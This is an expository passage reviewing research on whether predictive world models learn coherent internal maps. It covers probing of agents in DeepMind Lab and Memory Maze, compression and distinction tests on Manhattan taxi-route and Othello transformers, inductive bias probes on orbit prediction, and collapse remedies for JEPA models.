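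They also varied how closely ConvDRAW had to reproduce each image. The maps were best at an intermediate tolerance, a target error of about 0.001, and requiring more accurate images than that did not improve them. This comes close to testing image quality against representation quality within a single loss, but the tolerance applies to the generator's reconstructed frames, not to its forecasts.

The deterministic model gained less from longer horizons, as Gregor and colleagues had predicted. The further ahead a model predicts, the more often several futures are possible, and the worse a single averaged image describes them. For example, if an unseen building is equally likely to be red or blue, a model that must give one image minimizes its squared error by drawing the building purple. A generative model can instead give each colour a probability of one half.

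Later papers agree that the horizon matters but suggest other ways around the problem. According to *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026), one-step training determines the forecasts at every horizon when the world is linear with Gaussian noise and the state is fully visible, but not when the dynamics are nonlinear or when the model has only partial views and no memory. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* notes that one method, which predicts several future tokens jointly, can learn belief states only if its horizon is at least as long as the data's "observability horizon", roughly the number of future observations needed to tell hidden states apart. The paper's own method avoids this requirement by training the model to predict its next latent state, and uses longer horizons only to strengthen the training signal.

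Predicting only one step ahead can also help. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict the encoder's features for the next frame, using a transformer that reads the history. The agent scored far higher than DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing the current frame, on four memory and navigation tasks in DeepMind Lab, a suite of first-person 3D worlds. Almost all of the gain disappeared when they changed the target to the current frame's features. They then trained an image decoder on each agent's frozen latent states. Objects stayed in place over time in the images decoded from the new agent's states, but faded from those decoded from DreamerV3's. The experiment compared one-step prediction with reconstructing the current frame, so it doesn't show that predicting one step ahead works as well as predicting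 twelve.

### When the agent doesn't need the map

An agent with a better map does not necessarily score higher. Gregor and colleagues also trained agents by reward in DeepMind Lab. Adding the generative loss made the agents learn faster. Longer prediction horizons produced better maps than shorter ones but did not raise the agents' scores. Gregor and colleagues suggest that fixed features visible in the distance let an agent find its way to the goal without a map. Decoding was also less stable in this setting, perhaps because learning from reward kept changing the latent state that the probe was decoding.

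Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022), in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, also object that the DeepMind Lab skyline makes it trivial for an agent to locate itself. They built the Memory Maze, where an agent has to return repeatedly to coloured objects in a random maze without such landmarks. Their probe receives the agent's true position and has to recover where the walls or the objects are, so it tests only the map and not self-location, which contrastive prediction was best at.

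*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) reports some later scores on this benchmark. A probe on a recurrent Dreamer-type model correctly classified 95.0% of the squares in a 9 × 9 maze as wall or open floor, and 81.7% in a 15 × 15 maze. The recordings last 1,000 steps in both mazes, so part of the drop may be because the agent had not yet visited some areas of the larger maze.

Pasukonis and colleagues tested more directly whether prediction supplies what an agent needs to collect the objects. They trained a version of Dreamer on the task and let the error of an object-location probe train its memory as well, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the memory unchanged. In the 11 × 11 maze, the average score rose from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as a human player's 44.3. In the 15 × 15 maze, it rose from 5.6 to 14.7, still far below the human's 67.7. In the smallest maze, the original agent was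 already near the maximum, and the extra training made almost no difference. So in the medium and large mazes, the memory trained only with Dreamer's own losses either lacked information about the objects or stored it too poorly for the agent to use.

### Questions about a furnished room

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an agent retains what objects are as well as where they are. The agent's world is an L-shaped room, furnished at random in each episode with 2 to 20 objects. The objects come in 10 colours and 50 kinds (called shapes in the paper), from teddies to bathtubs. The agent sees only a small first-person image.

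The agent earns one point each time it reaches an object it has not yet visited. Once it has visited them all, the points become available again, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends after 900 steps. The reward encourages the agent to see the whole room but doesn't require it to name or describe anything.

The probe in this study is a question-answering decoder. It starts from the agent's internal state, reads a question such as "What shape is the red object?" and outputs a one-word answer. Das and colleagues train the decoder on the correct answers but, as with other probes, block its gradient from reaching the agent. They score the answer at the last step of the episode, when the object may have been out of view for a long time.

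They compared an agent without a predictive loss with two that also learned to predict up to 16 steps ahead. One used the contrastive loss from Guo and colleagues, the other the generative loss from Gregor and colleagues. Two further agents served as reference points. One received blank images, so it could only exploit regularities in the questions. The other was trained on the questions directly, with the gradient unblocked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for some of the nine question types.

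| Agent | Shape | Colour | Is there a …? | Count by shape | Count by colour | Colour of the object near another | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 4 | 10 | 63 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 29 |
| No prediction | 4 | 10 | 54 | 34 | 38 | 9 | 31 |
| Contrastive | 6 | 8 | 64 | 39 | 39 | 10 | 32 |
| Generative | 72 | 81 | 72 | 39 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Trained on the questions | 96 | 81 | 60 | 45 | 57 | 72 | 63 |

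The overall scores understate the difference, since an agent that sees nothing gets 29%. On shape questions, the decoder answers correctly 72% of the time from the generative agent's state but does little better than guessing from the contrastive agent's. Counting is the exception, as both agents score only 39% at counting by shape. The generative agent also beats the agent trained on the questions at telling whether an object is present, so that agent's scores are not a true upper limit. Das and colleagues suggest that learning all the question types and the exploration task at once may involve trade-offs.

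All the agents that could see explored well, and the two predictive agents collected the most reward. They visited every object more than once, so missing objects does not explain the contrastive agent's poor answers. That agent had learned to move around the room efficiently without keeping a readable record of what was in it.

The agent learned to predict only 16 steps ahead, or about half a second at the simulation's 30 frames per second, yet the generative agent's state still held answers at the end of a 30-second episode. Presumably this works because the agent keeps turning back towards objects it saw many seconds earlier, so it has to remember them to predict even the next half second.

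Das and colleagues checked whether the decoder was too weak. Giving it more computing steps improved its answers on the generative agent's state up to 12 steps, but more than that made them worse. No decoder did better than chance on the state of the agent without prediction, so the useful information probably isn't there. They did not report this check for the contrastive agent. A separate probe drew the room from above more accurately from the contrastive agent's state than from that of the agent without prediction, so the contrastive loss had added some information about the room. The contrastive agent's state may also contain some knowledge of the objects that the question decoder cannot extract.

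Das and colleagues also tested whether the decoder had merely memorised pairs of colours and shapes. They removed training questions with certain answers, such as a blue table, but kept those answered by a blue car or a green table. When the decoder read the generative agent's state, it answered questions about the missing combinations well above chance, though less accurately than those it was trained on. Colour and shape must therefore be at least partly separable in that state. Das and colleagues call the evidence that the agent itself stores colour and shape separately circumstantial, which seems right because the decoder may have done some of the separating.

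With all settings unchanged, the ranking also held in a rectangular DeepMind Lab room with six objects per episode. The generative agent again had the most readable state, while the contrastive agent and the one without prediction scored about the same.

### Two losses without a common score

These experiments don't establish that two models can both predict well while only one represents what is in the room. The generative loss scores forecast images, the contrastive loss scores choices among a particular set of alternatives, and none of the three studies compares the models' prediction quality on a common scale.

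The two agents' predictions could be put on a common scale by freezing both agents, training the same new image generator on each simulation network's output, and comparing how well the two forecast future frames. The contrastive agent might be much worse at predicting objects, which would be consistent with its poor representation of them. The studies do establish that training an agent to predict is not enough to give it readable knowledge of its surroundings. Whether it gains that knowledge also depends on the form of the prediction, and reward on the exploration task is a poor indicator of whether the knowledge is missing.

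### Were the false alternatives too easy?

The contrastive agent probably failed because of how its negatives were chosen. Das and colleagues say in their main text that these came from other episodes, and so from rooms with different furniture. If the agent's room contains a yellow bathtub and the false frame shows a purple helicopter, the agent may not need to remember anything else. Gregor and colleagues offered the same explanation for the poor maps in Random City. Tracking position precisely helps an agent distinguish moments within an episode, but in a varied world it can easily tell episodes apart without a map.

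Easy negatives also weaken the training signal. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) derives the gradient for a loss of this type and finds that each negative's contribution is weighted by the probability the network gives it of being the true example. A negative that the network cannot tell from the true example has a weight of 0.5, while one that it rejects with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01. As with next-frame prediction, the network solves the task from a small part of its information, and the rest of its latent state receives almost no gradient.

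Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021), in *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, produced the failure deliberately. Their world is a 5 × 5 grid with five objects that actions can move. The standard model's forecast ten steps ahead was closest to the correct state 100% of the time. When they made two of the objects immovable and changed nothing else, this score fell to 12%. The two fixed objects can be arranged in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, so their positions identify an episode almost uniquely. The model learned to locate those two and ignored the movement of the other three. When Biza and colleagues drew half of the negatives from the same episode, where the fixed objects' positions are always the same, the score rose to 95%.

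They also found that easy alternatives can inflate the prediction score. In the Atari game Space Invaders, the standard model picked the correct next state 99.8% of the time when the alternatives came from other episodes, but only 29.4% of the time when they came from the same episode. Adding same-episode negatives (incorrect alternatives) during training changed these figures to 98.3% and 77.9%. At ten steps, the standard model scored higher than the modified one with alternatives from other episodes (96.4% versus 46.5%), but lower with alternatives from the same episode (17.5% versus 37.7%). In Pong, however, the same training change lowered the ten-step score on both tests.

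Easy negatives can therefore cause this kind of failure. Das and colleagues tried to fix it by varying the number of negatives, the number of prediction steps and whether the negatives came from the same trajectory, but an appendix to their study reports that no version answered questions better than chance. Random City gives similar evidence, because its contrastive loss already included other moments from the same simulated sequence among the negatives, and the maps were still poor.

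This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that the agent failed only because it never had to compare views of one room. The choice of negatives may still be part of the problem. Biza and colleagues warn that negatives from the same episode have the opposite weakness, because a model can then ignore whatever stays constant throughout the episode. The colours and shapes of the furniture stay constant. The room in Das and colleagues' study also has the same L shape every time, so an agent that knows its future position and heading can predict where the walls will appear. That may be enough to reject most other frames from its own trajectory without knowing whether the object in the corner is a chair or a bathtub.

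A harder negative would differ from the true observation only in the fact that the agent ought to know. *ContraBAR* (2023) uses this approach for agents that must work out which of several tasks they face. An agent could take what the study calls a "shortcut" and tell true observations from false ones without identifying the task. *ContraBAR* therefore gives both the same state and action and changes only the reward, so that the agent's memory has to contain information about the reward rule. In the furnished room, the equivalent would be the same view from the same spot with one object swapped. Das and colleagues do not report trying such negatives, so contrastive prediction may fail to teach an agent what is in a room, or these versions of the task may never have required the agent to learn it.

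## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate predictions without a coherent map or law

The contrastive agents learned to pick out the true future without keeping a readable record of the furniture. A model can likewise predict the next symbol in a sequence without tracking the state behind it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and a model gives each column a probability of one seventh, whatever the players have done. Each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full in only 1 out of 1,001 possible boards. About 99.3% of boards have no full column, and on those boards every move the model proposes is legal.

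This model would score nearly perfectly on a test of legal next moves, although it contains no information about the board. The problem shows up only in a longer sequence, because the model would also accept 1,001 consecutive discs in the same column.

### Two tests on a small street map

Vafa and colleagues base their tests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules. It implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other. That sequence can be long. In the 1,000-row game, an empty board and a board with one disc in the first column allow the same moves for the next 999 turns. Checking one move at a time will almost always miss a model's failure to tell the two boards apart.

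The tests are easier to follow on a map of seven junctions joined by one-way streets.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | East to 2, or south to 3 |
| 2 | South to 4 |
| 3 | East to 4 |
| 4 | East to 5 |
| 5 | South to 6 |
| 6 | West to 7 |
| 7 | North to 4 |

A taxi at junction 1 can reach junction 4 by going east and then south, or south and then east. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "east, south" after one and "east, north" after the other, it is treating one place as two. Checking for this is called the compression test, because the model has to compress different histories into a single state. Compression precision is the share of pairs of routes to the same place for which the model allows the same continuations.

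The distinction test uses routes that end in different places. At junctions 2 and 5 the only legal turn is south, so a model that confuses them still gets the next turn right. The turn after that is east if the taxi started from junction 2 and west if it started from junction 5. The shortest sequence that is legal from junction 2 and illegal from junction 5 is therefore "south, east". Distinction recall is the share of such sequences that the model also allows from the first place and rejects from the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing sequences that are actually legal from the first place and illegal from the second.

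A model needs to pass both tests. The Connect-4 model allows every move in every position, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has a distinction recall of zero.

Trained networks give every turn a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its turns has a probability above 1%. Because they can't test every continuation, for the compression test they sample 30 that the model allows after one route in a pair and check whether it also allows them after the other. The pair fails if the model disallows any of them.

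### Manhattan as learned from taxi routes

They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route lists the origin and destination, followed by compass directions. The transformers learn to predict the next item in the list and never receive the map.

The first of three training sets contained 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the pick-up and drop-off points of a real taxi ride. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after random traffic delays were added to the streets. The third contained 91 million random walks. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

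| Training data | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two measures are the usual evidence for a world model, and all three trained networks do very well on both. Nearly every predicted turn is legal, and a linear probe on the last layer identifies the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But when two routes lead to the same place, the network trained on shortest routes allows the same continuations after both only 10% of the time.

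The random-walk network shows the gap most clearly. A probe can read the taxi's location from it almost perfectly, and it almost never confuses two different places, yet it fails the compression test half the time. So the network doesn't consistently use that location to make its predictions. The route already taken must still influence them, when only the current intersection and the destination should matter.

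The 50% comes from a strict test. The same network scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only one turn ahead. If the 30 continuations had 40 turns each, each pair of routes would have to pass 1,200 checks, and a network with an independent 1-in-1,700 chance of contradicting itself at each turn would fail about half the pairs. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raises the random-walk network's compression precision to 0.79 and leaves its distinction recall at 0.97. No threshold makes both scores perfect, since at one in a million its compression precision is 0.99 but its distinction recall is 0.11. The network therefore seems to have a somewhat inconsistent map rather than no map. The other two networks do badly on distinction at every threshold.

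Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of each network's routes. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route makes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds the false street that keeps the rest of the route legal for longest. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled "northwest" that head east, and flyovers that cross other streets.

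The algorithm has to draw a street for every illegal turn, so it will produce some strange maps whatever causes the errors. Vafa and colleagues therefore added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew a map from those routes. This map looked much more like Manhattan than the network's map did, so occasional random errors on top of a correct map do not explain the network's errors.

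The researchers used detours to test the practical effect of this. As a network generated a route, they occasionally replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% it fell to 8%. The training routes average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance per turn puts a detour in roughly a third of routes. A single detour therefore probably ruined most of the routes it affected. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour.

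Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random legal games. The championship network had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the random-game network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal moves, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game network. The random-game network, which is coherent by these stricter tests, is also the one whose board state earlier researchers had decoded and edited most successfully.

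### Five formulas for gravity

The taxi tests examine a network's own predictions, while *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network generalises from when it learns a new task. In the paper's example, Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits accurately by describing them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explained the orbits and applied to many other problems.

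A transformer was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. The R² is high partly because planets move little between observations. By the reported errors, a forecast that each planet stays where it is would already have an R² of about 0.998, measured against the average position in each orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that forecast's, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

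Their test is called an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it retrains the model. An inductive bias is what a learner assumes when it generalises from a few examples. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the true state of the solar system, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tune the network on 100 examples of this quantity and record its predictions for new cases. They do this for 100 different quantities, starting from the original network each time. If the network generalises from the true state, it should consistently give similar predictions for cases with similar states. Often it gave them different predictions, and it gave similar predictions for cases with very different states.

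Force is the most important quantity that depends on the state. Under Newton's law, it is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies.

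| Sample | Formula that best matched the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so neither the data nor the search explains the failure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no simple law, since a formula search returns a formula even when it is fitting noise.

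A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. Even a perfect predictor of orbits could therefore ignore the planet's mass, although the force depends on it. This could explain some of the failure, but not all of it. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit, which removes the effect of mass, and the force predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The recovered formula was m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance, as it should, but is still wrong.

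The fine-tuning test gave more mixed results in Othello. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the transformer on 100 examples and checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders leading to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining on move prediction had not improved either score. Pretraining did help a lot on more natural tasks. When asked which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining.

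Part of the explanation is that the networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at separating boards that allowed the same next moves and 0.63 at separating boards that allowed different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of next moves. One would expect this from training that mostly rewards getting the next move right.

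These results are compatible with the random-game network's near-perfect scores on the earlier Othello tests. A network can predict moves consistently, and represent the board in a way that a probe can read, without using that representation to learn an unrelated task from 100 examples.

### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Some of the failure with orbits comes from how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol. Before training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more related than those for any other two. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined these vectors in the trained network and found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network that predicts positions with an R² above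 0.9999 therefore starts from a rather poor linear map of space, although its later layers, or a nonlinear code, may hold a better one.

Liu and colleagues studied the problem on a simpler task, a point moving back and forth along a line. With D training symbols and V bins, the error of the linear map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting that takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins reduces the error but makes the predictions coarser.

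The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than symbols. Liu and colleagues attributed the problem to small errors that accumulated during rollouts until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the network to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than symbols at every training set size.

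Even then, the network did not learn Newton's account until a third change limited how many past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues trained some networks on the last 100 positions and others on only the last two, then used linear probes to test whether the networks encoded the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse.

| Positions the network can see | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² | Prediction error |
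|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Lower |

The reason is easiest to see from the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt and a planet of unit mass, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + F(rₜ)Δt²,

where F is the force. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its current speed, which takes only multiplication and subtraction. The force is the only difficult part. A network that sees just two positions therefore has little choice but to compute something equivalent to it. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse through the past points and follow the curve.

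So the network that represents the force more accurately makes worse predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore mean choosing the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one.

It is debatable whether the ellipse counts as a failure. In this dataset the sun's mass never changes, so the ellipse, the planet's position on it and its direction of travel determine the whole future path. A latent state that contains them is therefore an adequate belief state. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based account would carry over to situations very different from the training data, but they did not test this.

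Liu and colleagues also answered a narrower question than Vafa and colleagues did. With a fixed sun, the force depends only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier networks had to handle varying masses. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their two-position network would generalise from the force when learning a new task.

### Better data, another architecture or a longer horizon

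There is a strong case that the taxi networks failed because of their training data. A network that learned to reproduce shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. The distinction test would then count many legal continuations as forbidden, and the network would have low recall even though its predictions were accurate. The same applies to championship Othello, where good players avoid many legal moves.

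The comparison between the taxi networks supports this. The variety of the routes seems to matter more than their number. The random-walk network was larger than the shortest-route network and trained on more data, and either difference might explain its better scores. But the network trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet it scored hardly better than the shortest-route network. Varied data still didn't produce perfect compression in Manhattan, though it nearly did in Othello.

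Architecture matters too. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tested networks on a simple world in which a walker moves left and right along a line of five positions. Every trained network predicted legal moves 100% of the time. But in the fine-tuning test, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for separating different ones, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM's recurrent state probably suits this task better than the transformer's attention.

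Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, changed how a transformer looks back. STRIPS is a standard way to describe planning problems, in which each action requires certain facts to be true and makes other facts true or false. For example, walking through a door requires the door to be open. To know whether it is open, the network needs the most recent action that opened or closed it and can ignore all earlier ones. Ordinary attention spreads its weight over every matching action in the past. The researchers used "stick-breaking" attention, which gives the action at position j, as seen from position i, the weight

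S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1)),

where S measures how well two positions match, from 0 to 1. If the door opened at step 3 and closed at step 7, and both match perfectly, step 7 gets all the weight and step 3 gets none.

Transformers with this change generalised to long sequences of actions in five planning domains, while those with ordinary attention did not. Standard planning programs also solved problems with new starting points and goals using explicit rules extracted from the trained networks. This is a counterexample to the idea that learning which action can come next never yields a model good enough for planning. But the conditions were favourable, since the worlds were small and symbolic, the action sequences came from random walks, and the training data marked which actions were impossible. Records of taxi rides don't include that last kind of information.

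The last reply is that networks should predict further ahead, which improved the maps of agents exploring simulated cities. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) made an early argument for this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their task is to find a route through a graph in which several separate paths leave a central point and only one reaches the goal. During ordinary training, the network receives the correct route up to each step. After the first step, it can find each next one by looking up the only connection that leads onward. It therefore gets most steps right without planning and never learns to choose the first, which is the only hard decision. In some settings, training the network to predict several steps at once, without giving it the correct earlier steps, solved the problem.

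Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, tested a related method on the Manhattan benchmark. They trained networks on the shortest routes to predict the next four or eight turns instead of one. They theorize that predicting several turns brings the latent states of different histories that lead to the same future closer together, as the compression test requires.

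It can also make the representations of distinct states too similar. In a small example, the training data contained only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never appears in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues added a loss that compares the latent state predicted for a future step with the one the network computes after seeing the true turns in between.

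| Turns predicted in training | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.926 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.716 |
| 4, with added loss | 0.943 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 0.727 |
| 8, with added loss | 0.967 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 0.733 |

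The gains were small. Predicting more turns without the added loss raised compression precision by no more than the reported uncertainty of about 0.01. Distinction precision fell even though location became easier to read from the latent state, so the probe score would again have been misleading. The added loss improved compression precision and performance on detours somewhat further, but distinction precision stayed below that of the ordinary network.

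On this benchmark, changing the training data has helped far more than lengthening the prediction horizon. Vafa and colleagues' network, which was trained on random walks and predicted only one turn at a time, reached a compression precision of 0.50, while Zhong and colleagues' best network reached 0.14. Zhong and colleagues trained only on shortest routes in Manhattan, so a longer horizon might still help a network trained on more varied routes.

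## Predicting pixels or predicting features: what each kind of model keeps and drops

The networks trained on taxi routes received turns, and those trained on orbits received coordinates, so the researchers had already decided what was worth predicting. A 224 × 224 pixel camera image contains about 50,000 values per colour channel, and few of them matter for any given task. A world model that learns from images can predict the pixels or, like a JEPA, only the features its encoder produces. These two kinds of training tend to lose different information.

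### What pixel error rewards

Squared pixel error weights an object by the area it covers and its contrast with the surroundings. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a black image of 64 × 64 pixels contains a white ball of 2 × 2 pixels. A forecast that leaves out the ball has a total squared error of 4. A forecast that draws the ball perfectly but makes every other pixel too bright by 0.05, which is hard to see, has an error of about 10. Training on pixel error therefore penalizes a model less for leaving out the ball than for slightly brightening the background.

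Distance makes the problem worse. An obstacle ten times as far away covers about a hundredth as many pixels, although a fast car may need to react to it first. A large moving background, such as trees in the wind, changes much of the image at once, so a model with limited capacity can lower its loss most by modeling the background. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) uses the term "object-vanishing" for the tendency of such models to lose important objects. In the Pong experiments by Lu and colleagues, giving the ball more weight in the loss usually helped, which fits this account.

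In 2024, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun examined the limits of learning to perceive by reconstructing images. Their later work develops the alternative of predicting features, but in *LeJEPA* (2025) they also acknowledge that reconstruction has an advantage, because a latent state cannot be empty if a decoder must recover the image from it.

### Why an empty latent state can score perfectly

A JEPA has no such protection. Its prediction loss is

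L = ‖f(h(xₜ), aₜ) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where h is the encoder and f the predictor. In a pixel model, the camera fixes the target, but here the encoder supplies it and can make it easier to predict. In a complete collapse, every image gets the same vector, so the error is exactly zero and no probe can do better than guessing the mean. In milder cases, the latent states still differ from one another, but only along a few directions.

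One remedy uses a second encoder to produce the targets. Its weights are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's weights, and training sends no gradient through it, so the main encoder cannot reduce the loss by directly adjusting the target. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes the result as a moving target for the predictor. A constant encoder would still have zero error, so the method makes training less likely to produce one but does not rule it out. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method does not, in general, minimise a well-defined objective.

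A second remedy, VICReg, penalises low variance directly. For each number in the latent state, it measures the standard deviation across a batch of images and adds a penalty of

max(0, γ − standard deviation),

where γ is the required spread. Another term discourages the numbers from duplicating one another. A constant encoder has no spread and so pays the full penalty. These terms check only variances and correlations, however. A number that is +1 for half the images and −1 for the other half has a variance of 1, but records only one bit.

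The choice of remedy can have large effects. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained JEPAs with each method and used them to plan routes through unfamiliar mazes. The planner succeeded 54% of the time with variance terms and 4% with a slow-moving target encoder. Planning scores alone do not show whether the second model's latent states had collapsed or had failed in some other way.

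Balestriero and LeCun's remedy, SIGReg, requires the entire distribution of latent states to be a standard Gaussian, which is centred on zero and follows the same bell curve in every direction. Checking this directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions, so SIGReg projects the latent states onto many random lines and measures how far each projection is from that curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this by showing that two distributions are identical if their projections match on every line. A constant encoder fails the test, and so does the number that is always +1 or −1.

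They chose the Gaussian shape partly because of how linear probes behave. If latent states vary much more in some directions than in others, a regularised linear probe will always recover at least one fact with more bias than it would from an evenly spread cloud containing the same information. This worst-case argument applies when nobody knows which facts the probe will be used to recover. It concerns how information is arranged in the latent state, and does not guarantee that the encoder has included any particular fact.

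### Does a lower training loss mean a better representation?

Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's training loss predicts how well a linear classifier will do on the frozen encoder. Across runs with different settings, the rank correlation between loss and accuracy was about 85%. Dividing the loss by λ^0.4, where λ is the weight on the SIGReg regularization term, raised the correlation to nearly 99%. If this held for world models, researchers could choose the best representation without labels or probes.

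The loss combines prediction error and SIGReg, so the result does not show that prediction error alone is informative. Runs with similar accuracy could have quite different proportions of the two. The exponent of 0.4 comes from the same comparison with accuracy, so the 99% figure may partly reflect fitting.

More importantly, the experiments were on image classification. The network was trained to match the features of different views of the same photograph, such as two crops of a dog. The crops mostly share the dog, which is also what the classifier is trained to identify. Consecutive video frames, however, share whatever stays still, which may be the least useful part of the scene.

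### When the background never changes

Sobal and colleagues tested this with 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square. The model received the dot's movements as actions. They added a distracting background, either random noise or a photograph. In some videos the background changed every frame, while in others it stayed the same throughout but differed from one video to the next.

The JEPAs found the dot when the background kept changing but lost it when the background was fixed, because a fixed background allows the loss to reach zero even if the latent state contains nothing about the dot. Suppose the background is Gaussian noise and the encoder copies some of its values into the latent state. The next latent state is identical, so a predictor that outputs its own input has zero error. The values also vary from video to video and are independent of each other, so they satisfy VICReg's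 variance and correlation terms, and the total loss is zero.

The same solution would satisfy SIGReg, because the copied values are already Gaussian and only need scaling to unit variance. So a JEPA can minimize both LeJEPA loss terms without representing the only object that moves. The correlation found in photographs may therefore not hold in videos.

A second experiment replaced the background with two extra dots. One moved at random, and the other stayed still within each video. Sobal and colleagues encoded only the first frame, rolled the model forward with the actions, and used a linear probe to locate each dot. The table shows the typical error as a fraction of the square's side length.

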